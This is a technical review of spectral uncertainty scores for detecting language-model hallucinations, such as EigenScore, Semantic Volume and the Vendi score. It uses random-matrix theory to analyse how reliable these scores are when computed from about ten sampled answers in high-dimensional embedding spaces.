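# Statistical reliability of spectral uncertainty scores computed from few samples

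## How a handful of sampled answers becomes an uncertainty score

A language model generates text by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so it usually gives different answers when asked the same question several times. Researchers use these differences to gauge how uncertain the model is. Ten answers that agree suggest that training fixed the answer firmly, while ten unrelated answers suggest that the model is guessing. Researchers do this mainly to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements, when there is no reference answer to check against.

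Comparing the answers as strings doesn't work, because "Paris" and "It is Paris" mean the same thing. An earlier method, semantic entropy, sorts the answers into groups of equal meaning and computes the entropy of the groups' shares, but it ignores how similar the groups are to each other. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "apple", which this method treats as equally far from "granny smith" and "house". Spectral scores instead represent each answer as a vector, called its embedding, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. The score then summarises how widely the vectors spread, using the eigenvalues of a matrix (its spectrum, hence the name). There are typically only about ten vectors, each with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so every score below raises the statistical question of whether it is reliable when computed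 from so few answers.

### From one question to a matrix

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, introduced EigenScore, a score whose calculation includes all the usual steps. They sample K = 10 answers to a question at temperature 0.5. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution from which the model samples, so the text varies more. As the model generates text, each layer produces a vector for each token, called a hidden state. Chen and colleagues use the middle layer's hidden state at the last token of each answer as that answer's embedding. In LLaMA-7B, one of the models they tested, this embedding has d = 4,096 coordinates. They also truncate the top and bottom 0.2 per cent of activations in the next-to-last layer, because they suspect that these extreme values make the model repeat the same wrong answer with confidence.

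People who use a model through a company's interface can't access its hidden states. They can instead pass the finished text to a separate sentence encoder, as *Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does. Its encoder turns each text into a vector with 1,536 coordinates, and the method scales every vector to length one.

Each of these settings can change the score. The same model has different distributions of answers at temperatures 0.5 and 1.0, and so different true spreads. A score therefore describes the model together with its sampling settings, the layer or encoder used, and any later processing of the vectors.

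The K embeddings z₁, …, z_K form the columns of a matrix Z with d rows. The Gram matrix G = ZᵀZ is a K × K table whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of zᵢ and zⱼ. For vectors of length one, this is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Ten answers give 45 distinct pairs, so for unit vectors a spectral score depends only on those 45 cosines.

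A covariance matrix summarizes the same data by coordinate. It is d × d. Each off-diagonal entry measures how two coordinates vary together across answers, and each diagonal entry is the variance of one coordinate. The sample covariance is computed from the K sampled answers and estimates the population covariance, which is the matrix that infinitely many answers to the same prompt would give.

Both matrices are symmetric, and a symmetric matrix stretches or shrinks space along a set of perpendicular directions, called its eigenvectors, by factors called its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is the variance of the answers along its eigenvector, and the eigenvalues sum to the total variance. If the answers form a cigar-shaped cloud, one eigenvalue is large and the others are small, while a round cloud gives eigenvalues of about equal size.

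The product of a Gram matrix's eigenvalues is its determinant, which is a squared volume. Li and colleagues show this with two unit vectors at an angle θ. Their Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal and cos θ elsewhere, so its determinant is 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ, the square of the area of the parallelogram that the vectors span. Three vectors span a slanted box, and more vectors span its higher-dimensional equivalent. When the answers' vectors point in nearly the same direction, the volume is close to zero. Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that a single exact duplicate makes it zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so scores built on the log-determinant add a small constant, the ridge term, to every eigenvalue.

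The Gram matrix and the covariance matrix have the same nonzero eigenvalues, provided that both come from the same vectors with the same centring and the same scaling. The proof is short. Suppose that ZᵀZa = λa for some vector a and some λ other than zero. Multiply both sides by Z:

ZZᵀ(Za) = λ(Za).

So Za is an eigenvector of the d × d matrix ZZᵀ, with the same eigenvalue λ. It cannot be the zero vector, because its squared length is aᵀZᵀZa, which equals λ times the squared length of a. In the same way, multiplying an eigenvector of ZZᵀ by Zᵀ gives an eigenvector of ZᵀZ with the same eigenvalue. Dividing both matrices by K divides all their eigenvalues by K. The spectra differ only in that the larger matrix has at least d − K additional zeros. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) restates a version of the proof that covers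 infinitely many dimensions.

This is why the calculation takes very little computing. A program can find the eigenvalues of a 10 × 10 matrix without ever forming the 4,096 × 4,096 one, which has 16.8 million entries. Friedman and Dieng use the same identity in the opposite direction. When samples far outnumber features, they decompose the feature covariance because it is the smaller matrix.

Published scores differ in how they centre the answer vectors. An ordinary covariance subtracts the average answer from every vector. Entropy scores usually subtract nothing, so Walha and colleagues call their matrix a "non-central" covariance. EigenScore subtracts the average of each vector's own d coordinates from that vector. Chen and colleagues call the resulting K × K matrix a covariance matrix, but because of this centring, its eigenvalues are not those of the covariance across answers.

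### What each score does with the eigenvalues

EigenScore is (1/K) log det(Σ + αI), where Σ is the K × K matrix just described, I is the identity matrix and α = 0.001. This equals the average logarithm of Σ's eigenvalues after adding 0.001 to each. Li and colleagues' Semantic Volume is also a log-determinant, but it uses a much smaller constant, 10⁻¹⁰, and doesn't divide by K. They sample 20 answers and, before forming the Gram matrix, use principal component analysis (projection onto the directions of greatest variance) to reduce the 1,536 coordinates to 20. They also use the score to measure how ambiguous a question is, based on 20 rewordings of it, and in that case they keep only 10 coordinates. Both papers link the log-determinant to the differential entropy of a Gaussian distribution.

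Halving any eigenvalue lowers the log-determinant by 0.69, even if that eigenvalue accounts for only a thousandth of the variance. By contrast, a direction with a tiny share of the variance contributes almost nothing to the von Neumann entropy, which physicists devised for mixed quantum states. To compute this entropy, one divides the eigenvalues by their sum to get shares p₁, …, p_K that add up to one, and then calculates −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. The result is zero when all the answers coincide and log K when their unit vectors are at right angles to one another.

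Nikitin and colleagues applied this entropy to language models without using embeddings. For each pair of answers, they use a separate classifier to label, in both directions, whether one entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. They give entailment a weight of 1, neither 0.5 and contradiction 0, and add the weights for the two directions. These sums are the edge weights of a graph whose nodes are the answers. From the graph's Laplacian L (the diagonal matrix of each node's total weight, minus the matrix of weights), they compute the heat kernel exp(−tL), with t = 0.3 as the default, and scale it so that its diagonal sums to one. The resulting matrix contains graded similarities and has no negative eigenvalues. Every such matrix is the Gram matrix of some set of vectors, so the algebra above still applies. By default, they sample 10 answers at temperature 1.

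Earlier work left kernels on embeddings for future research, and Walha and colleagues developed them in a method called Spectral Uncertainty. They measure similarity with the radial basis function kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which falls from 1 towards 0 as two embeddings move apart; γ sets how fast. (Here γ is a kernel width, not the ratio of dimensions to samples.) A second language model first writes up to 10 clarifications of the question, and the model under study then gives 10 answers to each. The entropy of all the answers pooled, minus the average entropy of the answers within a clarification, measures how much of the uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the question. The pooled entropy is computed from as many as 100 answers, while the entropy within each clarification is computed from 10. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) uses the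 same decomposition with γ = 1 throughout, and notes that one of the original experiments used γ = 100.

The Vendi score is the exponential of the von Neumann entropy. Friedman and Dieng took the idea from ecology, where the exponential of an entropy counts the effective number of species in a habitat. A Vendi score of 4 means the sample is as diverse as four completely dissimilar items. The score ranges from 1 for identical items to n for n mutually orthogonal ones. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) lists the score in the same exponential form among current measures. Because the exponential function is increasing, the Vendi score and the entropy rank prompts in the same order.

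The name "effective rank" is used for two different numbers, which causes some confusion. The rank of a matrix is a whole number. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) proposed a real-valued extension, the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values. Singular values are the stretching factors of a matrix, which need not be square. For a Gram matrix they equal the eigenvalues, so Friedman and Dieng are right to describe the Vendi score as the effective rank of the similarity matrix. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies the definition to the embedding matrix Z, whose singular values are the square roots of the Gram eigenvalues. Taking square roots increases the small values' share of the total.

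Wang and colleagues sample 10 answers at temperature 1.0 and use the last token's vector from the middle layer. Their formula also accepts vectors from several layers of the same answer, which enlarges the matrix without adding independent draws. They state that effective rank equals true rank only when the rank is 1 or the columns are orthogonal and of equal length. This is slightly too strong, because a matrix containing two copies each of two orthogonal unit vectors has rank 2 and effective rank 2. A model that splits its answers evenly between two phrasings would produce such a matrix.

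The remaining score squares the eigenvalues, whereas effective rank takes their square roots. Its formula is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which neuroscientists call the participation ratio and use to measure the dimensionality of brain activity. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) also applies it to artificial networks. The same formula is the order-2 score in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), which extends the Vendi score to a family of orders, with higher orders giving more weight to the dominant directions. A participation ratio normally uses the eigenvalues of a centred covariance, while an order-2 Vendi score uses those of an uncentred Gram matrix. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (Ospanov and Farnia, 2024) writes the order-2 score without eigenvalues. For unit vectors, it equals one divided by the average squared cosine over all K² pairs,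 including each answer paired with itself.

In the table, λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix after whatever centring or projection the method applies, and pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλⱼ.

| Score | Formula | Published settings |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | (1/K) Σ log(λᵢ + 0.001) | 10 answers, temperature 0.5; last token, middle layer |
| Semantic Volume | Σ log(λᵢ + 10⁻¹⁰) | 20 answers, temperature 1; unit-length sentence embeddings cut from 1,536 to 20 coordinates |
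| Von Neumann entropy | −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ | Kernel Language Entropy: 10 answers, temperature 1, heat kernel with t = 0.3. Spectral Uncertainty: 10 answers for each of up to 10 clarifications, temperature 0.5 |
| Vendi score | exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) | Any similarity function that gives an item a similarity of 1 with itself; no fixed sample size |
| Effective rank of Z | exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), with qᵢ = √λᵢ / Σ√λⱼ | 10 answers, temperature 1.0; last token, middle layer |
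| Order-2 score, participation ratio | (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² | No fixed sample size |

### Three answers worked by hand

Suppose three answers have embeddings of length one, and every pair has cosine c. This example also assumes that each embedding's coordinates average zero, so EigenScore's centring changes nothing, and it omits the projection step of Semantic Volume. The Gram matrix then has ones on the diagonal and c everywhere else. Multiplying it by (1, 1, 1) gives (1 + 2c) times that vector, and multiplying it by (1, −1, 0) or (1, 1, −2) gives (1 − c) times the vector. The eigenvalues are therefore 1 + 2c, 1 − c and 1 − c.

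With c = 0.95 the vectors are nearly parallel, about 18 degrees apart, and the eigenvalues are 2.9, 0.05 and 0.05. With c = 0.05 they are nearly orthogonal, about 87 degrees apart, and the eigenvalues are 1.1, 0.95 and 0.95.

For the nearly parallel answers, the determinant is 2.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00725, and its natural logarithm is −4.93. The box spanned by the three vectors has a volume of √0.00725 = 0.085, compared with 1 for a perfect cube. The eigenvalue shares are 0.967, 0.017 and 0.017, which give an entropy of 0.033 + 0.068 + 0.068 = 0.169 and a Vendi score of exp(0.169) = 1.18. Effective rank uses the square roots of the eigenvalues, which are 1.703, 0.224 and 0.224. Their shares are 0.792, 0.104 and 0.104, which give an entropy of 0.655 and a score of exp(0.655) = 1.93. The order-2 score is 9/(8.41 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) = 1.07. The values in the right-hand column come from the same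 steps applied to the other set of eigenvalues.

| Score | Nearly parallel (c = 0.95) | Nearly orthogonal (c = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | −1.629 | −0.001 |
| Semantic Volume | −4.927 | −0.007 |
| Von Neumann entropy | 0.169 | 1.096 |
| Vendi score | 1.184 | 2.993 |
| Effective rank of Z | 1.926 | 2.998 |
| Order-2 score | 1.070 | 2.985 |

Every score is higher for the scattered answers than for the similar ones. The three scores that count an effective number of answers agree to within half a per cent on the scattered answers, but they differ on the similar ones, where the count is 1.07, 1.18 or 1.93 depending on the formula. Effective rank gives 1.93, while the order-2 score gives 1.07, because effective rank uses the square roots of the eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue is 58 times each of the small ones, but its square root is only 7.6 times theirs. Readers therefore need to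 know which formula produced a reported "effective number of distinct meanings".

The log-determinant depends even more on the small eigenvalues. The two small ones contribute −3.00 each to the total of −4.93, and the large one contributes +1.06, although the small ones make up only about 3 per cent of the sum of the eigenvalues.

The choice of kernel can give similar answers a high entropy. Two unit vectors with cosine 0.95 lie at a squared distance of 0.1. The radial basis function kernel gives them a similarity of 0.90 when γ = 1 (a wide kernel) and 0.00005 when γ = 100 (a narrow one). Three answers with pairwise cosine 0.95 then have an entropy of 0.28 with the wide kernel and 1.10 with the narrow one, which is almost the maximum of log 3. Both values of γ appear in the published experiments.

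### Estimating a property and ranking prompts

An uncertainty score can be judged by how well it estimates a property of the model's answer distribution or by how well it ranks prompts, with high scores going to wrong answers. A score can do well by one criterion and fail by the other. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025), which tests 19 methods including EigenScore and Kernel Language Entropy, notes that the field has no universally accepted definition of uncertainty estimation for language models. It treats the scores as proxies for correctness, which is the ranking view. The scores' names, which include terms like "entropy" and "effective number", suggest the estimation view.

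Ospanov and Farnia define a population score for the Vendi family by applying the same formula to the eigenvalues of the population covariance. The score from K answers is then an estimator of the population score, so the standard vocabulary of estimation applies.

Bias is the average of the estimator over all possible draws of K answers, minus the target. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimator from its own average, so it measures how much the score varies across repeated draws from the same prompt. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. An estimator is consistent if it converges to the target as K grows without limit while the model, the prompt and d stay fixed. Consistency does not guarantee a small error at K = 10. For the Vendi score with a cosine kernel, Ospanov and Farnia show that a number of samples proportional to d is enough for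 convergence.

Log-determinant scores fit this scheme less easily. Each additional answer adds a row and a column to their matrix, so it is not obvious what fixed quantity EigenScore would estimate at both K = 10 and K = 20.

Entropy and dimensionality estimates are known to be biased in small samples. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction* acknowledges this bias in its own entropies, and *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* corrects the participation ratio for it. The bias can be large. Suppose a model has 50 equally likely answers to prompt A, all mutually orthogonal, and 12 such answers to prompt B, so that the population Vendi scores are 50 and 12. Ten draws contain on average 9.1 distinct answers for A and 7.0 for B, and a Vendi score cannot exceed the number of distinct answers. A score near 9 is useless as an estimate of 50. A still ranks above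 B on average, but the fourfold gap has shrunk so much that an unlucky draw can reverse the order. A bias of the same size for every prompt would leave the ranking unchanged, but this one compresses the top of the scale, where a detector of guesswork is supposed to operate.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well a score ranks answers. Li and colleagues describe it as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong answers score 2.9 and 1.4, and three right ones score 1.1, 1.2 and 1.8. Of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong answer scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. The answer labeled right or wrong is often not one of those used to compute the score. Nikitin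 and colleagues, for instance, draw an additional answer at temperature 0.1 and have another language model compare it with the reference, but compute the uncertainty from the ten answers sampled at temperature 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the von Neumann entropy and the Vendi score have the same AUROC on any dataset, as do a log-determinant and the same log-determinant divided by a fixed K. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that the score is accurate as an estimate. An accurate estimate doesn't ensure a high AUROC either, because a model that gives the same false answer every time has a spread of zero, and a perfect estimator would return zero. Li and colleagues place such confident errors outside the scope of their method.

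The score's numerical value matters when someone has to pick a threshold above which the system declines to answer. Bakman and colleagues chose thresholds on one dataset to catch a given share of wrong answers, then measured how far the share caught on trivia questions was from that target. For EigenScore on Llama-3-8B, the average miss was 0.04 when the thresholds also came from trivia questions and 0.295 when they came from school mathematics problems. A score can rank the prompts within each dataset sensibly even if its typical values differ between datasets.

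### Ten answers against 4,096 coordinates

Ten embeddings in 4,096 dimensions contain 40,960 numbers, but the population covariance they are used to estimate has 4,096 × 4,097 / 2, or about 8.4 million, distinct entries. The identity between the two matrices implies that at most 10 of the 4,096 sample eigenvalues can be nonzero, and at most 9 once the average answer has been subtracted. The other 4,086 are zero for any model because there are only ten samples, so they give no information about whether the model's answers vary in those directions. There are about 410 dimensions per sample, whereas classical statistics assumes that samples greatly outnumber dimensions.

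How much this matters depends on the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions that carry the population variance. If a factual question has three plausible answers, each always phrased in much the same way, nearly all the variance may lie in two or three directions, and ten samples could then describe it reasonably well. Answers to an open-ended question could vary along hundreds of directions. If the answers are unit vectors scattered evenly over D directions, the average squared cosine between two different answers is 1/D, so the order-2 score from K answers is approximately K/(1 + (K − 1)/D). With K = 10, the score is about 9.6 when D is 200 and just under 10 when D is 2,000.

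## How eigenvalues behave when samples are fewer than dimensions

To judge whether the spectrum of ten embeddings is meaningful, we need to know what spectrum ten vectors with no structure would have. Random-matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of matrices with random entries, describes this spectrum for vectors that vary equally in every direction. Their sample eigenvalues are far from the population eigenvalues, but in a predictable way. From here on, γ stands for the aspect ratio d/K, not a kernel width.

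### The Marchenko–Pastur law

The mathematicians Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published the central result in 1967. In its simplest form, the K embeddings are independent of one another, and their coordinates are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The population covariance is then the identity matrix, and all d of its eigenvalues equal 1. The sample covariance is S = ZZᵀ/K, with no sample average subtracted. Let K and d grow together while d/K approaches γ. The histogram of the eigenvalues of S then approaches a fixed curve with density

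f(x) = √((x − a)(b − x)) / (2πγx), for x between a = (1 − √γ)² and b = (1 + √γ)².

If γ is greater than 1, the curve describes only a fraction 1/γ of the eigenvalues, and the remaining 1 − 1/γ are exactly zero. *Signal Processing in Large Systems* (Couillet and Debbah, 2011) outlines a derivation for engineers. If the common variance is v instead of 1, both edges are multiplied by v. *Quantifying the failure of symmetry learning in linear diffusion models* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) applies this form to image-generating models trained on too few samples.

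*The Eigenvalues of Random Matrices* (2021) notes that independent entries that are not Gaussian lead to the same limit, and that Marchenko and Pastur treated a wider class of matrices, for which no such explicit formula exists. The law describes only the proportions of eigenvalues, so it would allow a few stray ones outside the interval. Couillet and Debbah cite a theorem that rules these out in the limit if the entries have a finite fourth moment (roughly, if extreme values are rare enough).

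Even when every population eigenvalue is 1, the sample eigenvalues spread over an interval. In *Mathematics of Data Science*, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) plot the case of 1,000 samples in 500 dimensions, where the Marchenko–Pastur law puts the edges of that interval at 0.09 and 2.91. They warn that someone who saw only this spectrum could conclude that the data had low-dimensional structure, when it has none.

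The eigenvalues spread out because of accidental correlations between the vectors. Two unit vectors with cosine c have a Gram matrix with eigenvalues 1 + c and 1 − c, which differ whenever c is not zero. Independent random vectors in D dimensions are almost never exactly orthogonal, and their cosine is typically about 1/√D in size. By Wigner's semicircle law, a symmetric K × K matrix of independent random entries with variance 1 has eigenvalues between about −2√K and 2√K. Scaling the entries by 1/√D to match the cosines and adding the ones on the diagonal gives Gram eigenvalues between about 1 − 2√(K/D) and 1 + 2√(K/D). For ten vectors in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.90 to 1.10. The exact edges of the Marchenko–Pastur law, in the same units, are 0.904 and 1.101.

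The same effect seems paradoxical in the larger d × d matrix, as Couillet and Debbah explain with an example. If there are twice as many dimensions as samples and both grow, every entry of the sample covariance converges to the corresponding entry of the identity matrix, yet half of the sample covariance's eigenvalues are zero, while the identity's are all one. The error in each entry is small, but there are so many entries that together the errors produce a very different spectrum.

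Making the spread negligible takes many samples because, as Couillet and Debbah point out, its edges approach 1 slowly, at a rate of √γ. They estimate that 100 antennas need at least 10,000 observations to bring eigenvalue errors down to the order of a tenth. At the same ratio, 4,096 equally variable directions would need 409,600 answers.

### Ten answers in 4,096 directions, and in 30

With K = 10 and d = 4,096, γ is 409.6 and its square root is 20.24, so the edges are 19.24² ≈ 370 and 21.24² ≈ 451. Ten of the sample eigenvalues lie roughly between these edges and the other 4,086 are zero, although every population eigenvalue is 1. The sample eigenvalues still average 1, so the total variance is about right, but it is all in ten directions.

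The law describes the limit as K goes to infinity, and here K is only ten. For Gaussian coordinates, however, there are results for finite matrices. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) gives a theorem of Gordon's under which the smallest singular value of Z is on average at least √d − √K, and the largest at most √d + √K. Squaring these bounds and dividing by 10 again gives 370 and 451. A companion inequality shows that, in a single draw, all ten eigenvalues lie between 335 and 492 with a probability of at least 97.8 per cent.

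El Karoui (2008), in *On the largest eigenvalue of Wishart matrices with identity covariance*, studied how much the largest eigenvalue varies. After centring and scaling, it approximately follows the Tracy–Widom distribution. El Karoui simulated 10,000 Gaussian matrices of several sizes, including 10 × 4,000, which is almost the same as the 10 × 4,096 case here. At that size, 50.6 per cent of the largest eigenvalues fell below the theoretical median and 95.1 per cent below the theoretical 95th percentile, so the approximation is accurate with only ten samples for this kind of noise. For d = 4,096, it gives a median of 444 and puts nine draws in ten between 435 and 455. A little more than a tenth of draws exceed the edge of 451.

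The eigenvalues spread out much more if the answers vary equally in only 30 directions and not at all in the other 4,066. Each embedding still has 4,096 coordinates, and S still has ten nonzero eigenvalues. But a suitable rotation leaves only 30 coordinates that ever differ from zero, so the relevant ratio is 30/10 = 3. The edges are now 0.54 and 7.46, so the largest sample eigenvalue can be about 14 times the smallest nonzero one. With 4,096 equal directions, it is at most about 22 per cent larger.

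| Equally variable directions | Directions ÷ samples (K = 10) | Lower edge | Upper edge | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 409.6 | 370 | 451 | 1.2 |
| 300 | 30 | 20.0 | 42.0 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.54 | 7.46 | 14 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.009 | 4.39 | 482 |

None of these populations has any structure within its own directions, yet the spectrum in the last row looks dominated by one or two meanings. The finite-sample guarantee also weakens as the number of directions falls. For 30 directions, the same inequality allows any value from 0 to 13.5.

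Real populations rarely have equal eigenvalues, so "number of directions" needs a definition that covers unequal ones. For Gaussian answers with mean zero, a short calculation supplies it. Let D be the participation ratio of the population eigenvalues. Divide the ten nonzero sample eigenvalues by their expected mean. Their average squared distance from 1 is then exactly (K + 1)/D, whatever the population eigenvalues are. The dimension d does not appear. With D = 4,096 the typical deviation is 5 per cent, and with D = 30 it is 61 per cent. D is therefore the effective dimension that governs the relative spread. (Estimating D from ten answers is another matter, because the sample participation ratio is biased.)

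Knowing D doesn't give the full shape of the spectrum. For that there is a general form of the law, which Couillet and Debbah credit to Bai and Silverstein. Write ℓ₁, …, ℓ_d for the population eigenvalues, and m(z) for the average of 1/(μ − z) over the K eigenvalues μ of G/K, where z is a complex number. For large matrices, m(z) approximately solves

m(z) = −1 / ( z − (1/K) Σⱼ ℓⱼ / (1 + ℓⱼ m(z)) ).

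A computer can solve this equation by starting from a guess and repeatedly substituting the result back in. The density of the sample eigenvalues at a point x is the imaginary part of m(z) divided by π, with z just above x in the complex plane. A direction with ℓⱼ = 0 adds nothing to the sum, so the 4,066 empty directions drop out here too.

### More dimensions with the same ten answers

In the Marchenko–Pastur limit, the number of samples grows along with the dimension. Jung and Marron (2009), in *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context*, instead keep the number of samples fixed while the dimension grows. This second limit describes ten answers to a prompt at least as well as the first. Jung and Marron regard both limits as informative, just as the normal and Poisson distributions are both useful approximations to the binomial.

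In their limit, the Gram matrix divided by the total population variance approaches the identity matrix. The vectors become equal in length and perpendicular to each other, so every pair is the same distance apart. The points form the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. *The Multi-Query Paradox in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) illustrates this with ten Gaussian vectors in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 dimensions. In heatmaps of the scaled Gram matrix, the off-diagonal entries are substantial in 10 dimensions and fade as the dimension grows, until the matrix looks like the identity.

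Equal eigenvalues are a problem for uncertainty scores because they give the maximum entropy, as *Eigenvalue Calibration for Semantic Embeddings of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Ten answers with unrelated meanings would produce equal eigenvalues, but so would ten answers with the same meaning if the embeddings had been centred and only wording noise remained, spread thinly over thousands of directions. The eigenvalues in the two cases differ only in overall scale, which entropy and effective-rank scores divide out, so these scores can't distinguish them.

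Whether the simplex appears depends on the population eigenvalues. Jung and Marron's main condition is that the participation ratio grows without limit as d grows. They also require that the rotated and rescaled coordinates are not too strongly dependent. The first condition holds if all eigenvalues are equal, or if a few are larger but grow more slowly than d. It fails if only a few are nonzero, if they shrink exponentially, or if the largest grow in proportion to d.

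A power-law spectrum, in which the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−β), meets the condition for β up to 1 but not above it. At d = 4,096, the participation ratio is about 1,800 for β = 0.5, 48 for β = 1 and 5.5 for β = 1.5. For β = 1.5, it would never exceed 5.7 however many coordinates the embedding had.

When the condition fails because a few directions dominate, adding dimensions doesn't make the Gram matrix predictable. *Asymptotic Properties of Support Vector Machines in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (2026) describes the limiting Gram matrix as random and dependent on which samples were drawn. A score computed from it therefore varies from one set of ten answers to the next, even as the number of dimensions goes to infinity.

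### One strong direction among many weak ones

Suppose that the answers do differ in one systematic way, for example between two competing claims, and that everything else is noise. The spiked model represents this by a population covariance with one eigenvalue ℓ greater than 1 and all the others equal to 1. One might expect the strong direction to stand out whenever ℓ is clearly above 1. In fact it stands out only if ℓ exceeds 1 + √γ. Below this threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue converges to the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur interval, as if there were no strong direction at all. Above it, the largest sample eigenvalue converges to

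ℓ + γℓ/(ℓ − 1).

Bandeira and colleagues derive this by treating the strong direction as a small change to a pure-noise matrix and finding where the changed matrix can have an eigenvalue outside the noise interval. Their example uses 1,000 samples in 500 dimensions, where the threshold is 1.71. A population eigenvalue of 2.5 produces a visible outlier near 3.3, but when the population eigenvalue is 1.5, the histogram looks like pure noise.

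For ten answers in 4,096 dimensions, the threshold is 21.2, so a direction with 20 times the variance of any other does not stand out from the noise. A population eigenvalue of 50 passes the threshold and appears in the sample at 50 + 409.6 × 50/49 = 468. About 410 of that is noise from the weak directions, which add the same amount to each of the other nine sample eigenvalues. A fiftyfold difference in variance therefore produces a sample eigenvalue only 4 per cent above the noise edge of 451.

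Even that gap is unreliable with only ten answers. Along a direction with a true variance of 50, the sample variance of ten Gaussian draws has a standard deviation of 50 × √(2/10), or about 22, which is more than the gap of 17. The strong direction will therefore stand out clearly from the noise in some sets of ten answers but not in others. The threshold describes behavior in the limit, so it cannot serve as a test on a single set of answers.

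The corresponding eigenvector is even less reliable, which matters to anyone who interprets eigenvectors as meanings. Couillet and Debbah's formula gives a squared cosine of about 0.09 between this eigenvector and the true direction for ℓ = 50, compared with 1 for perfect alignment.

These figures also depend on the effective dimension. If the noise fills 30 directions instead of 4,096, the threshold falls to 1 + √3 ≈ 2.7. Bandeira and colleagues mention that one can correct an inflated eigenvalue by solving the formula for ℓ, which is the simplest case of the shrinkage methods for covariance matrices.

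### How real embeddings differ

The embeddings of actual answers violate most of the assumptions above. First, their mean is far from zero. *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) collected 100 replies from each of several models to the same chat message. Without the chat history, the average similarity between two replies from the same model was between 0.75 and 0.78. For unit vectors, the expected cosine between two independent answers equals the squared length of their mean vector. If these similarities are cosines, the shared mean accounts for about three quarters of an uncentred matrix. The matrix for ten such vectors would have one eigenvalue of about 7.75 and nine that average 0.25.

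*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Even when two answers to one prompt expressed different ideas, their median cosine was 0.70 to 0.72, compared with about 0.11 for answers to different prompts. A fifth to a third of the different-idea pairs had a cosine above 0.8. The noise model's baseline of right angles (a cosine of 0) is therefore wrong for uncentred answers to a single question, because even answers with different ideas typically have a cosine of about 0.7.

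The size of the shared component depends heavily on which vector one extracts. *Lost in State Space* (2026) used Mamba, a language model that carries a running internal state instead of using attention, to embed ten sentences on subjects such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza. The final states had an average cosine of 0.9999, compared with 0.453 when the same model's outputs were averaged over all tokens. Subtracting the mean removes the shared component but leaves one fewer nonzero eigenvalue.

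Embeddings are still uneven, or anisotropic, after centring. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) traces this finding for word vectors to work by Mu and Viswanath in 2018 and reports that it persists in the token embeddings of six recent large models. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) describes whole-text embeddings from language models as typically concentrated in a narrow subspace. Theory also suggests that token spectra are steep. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) assumes that word frequencies follow a power law with an exponent above 1 and that different tokens' vectors are nearly orthogonal. The eigenvalues then roughly follow the frequencies, which puts them on the side of Jung and Marron's boundary where the simplex does not form. This argument covers only tokens, and the embedding of a complete answer could behave differently.

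Published variance shares give an upper bound on the effective dimension. If the top r components hold a share s of the variance, the participation ratio is at most r/s². *Learning What to Forget* (2026) examined centred, unit-length embeddings with 4,096 coordinates from a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The top 50 components held 47 per cent of the variance for toxic texts and 40 per cent for safe ones, so the participation ratios were at most 226 and 313. Answers to a single prompt should vary in fewer ways than these collections of many different texts.

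Schaeffer and colleagues studied a closer case, asking each of 15 models for 50 metaphors on each of 12 topics. Two components held between 25 and 41 per cent of the variance, depending on the topic and the encoder, so the participation ratio was at most 32 in the most spread-out case and at most 12 in the most concentrated. Yet it took 60 to 110 components to reach 90 per cent, because the spectrum declines smoothly and has a long tail. A single model's answers may differ from the pooled answers of fifteen, but these are the best figures available for open-ended answers. They suggest that the bottom two rows of the table above are more realistic than the top row, since no real embedding has 4,096 equal directions. In those bottom rows, sampling noise alone makes the eigenvalues very unequal.

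Exact repetition is a different kind of violation. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the study that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined, found phrases repeated word for word in responses from the same model, even to open-ended questions. Short factual answers can be identical. If seven of ten answers are "Paris", three are "Lyon", and the two embeddings are orthogonal unit vectors, the Gram matrix has eigenvalues 7, 3 and eight zeros. By contrast, the Gram matrix of ten Gaussian vectors that vary in ten or more directions has ten nonzero eigenvalues with probability 1.

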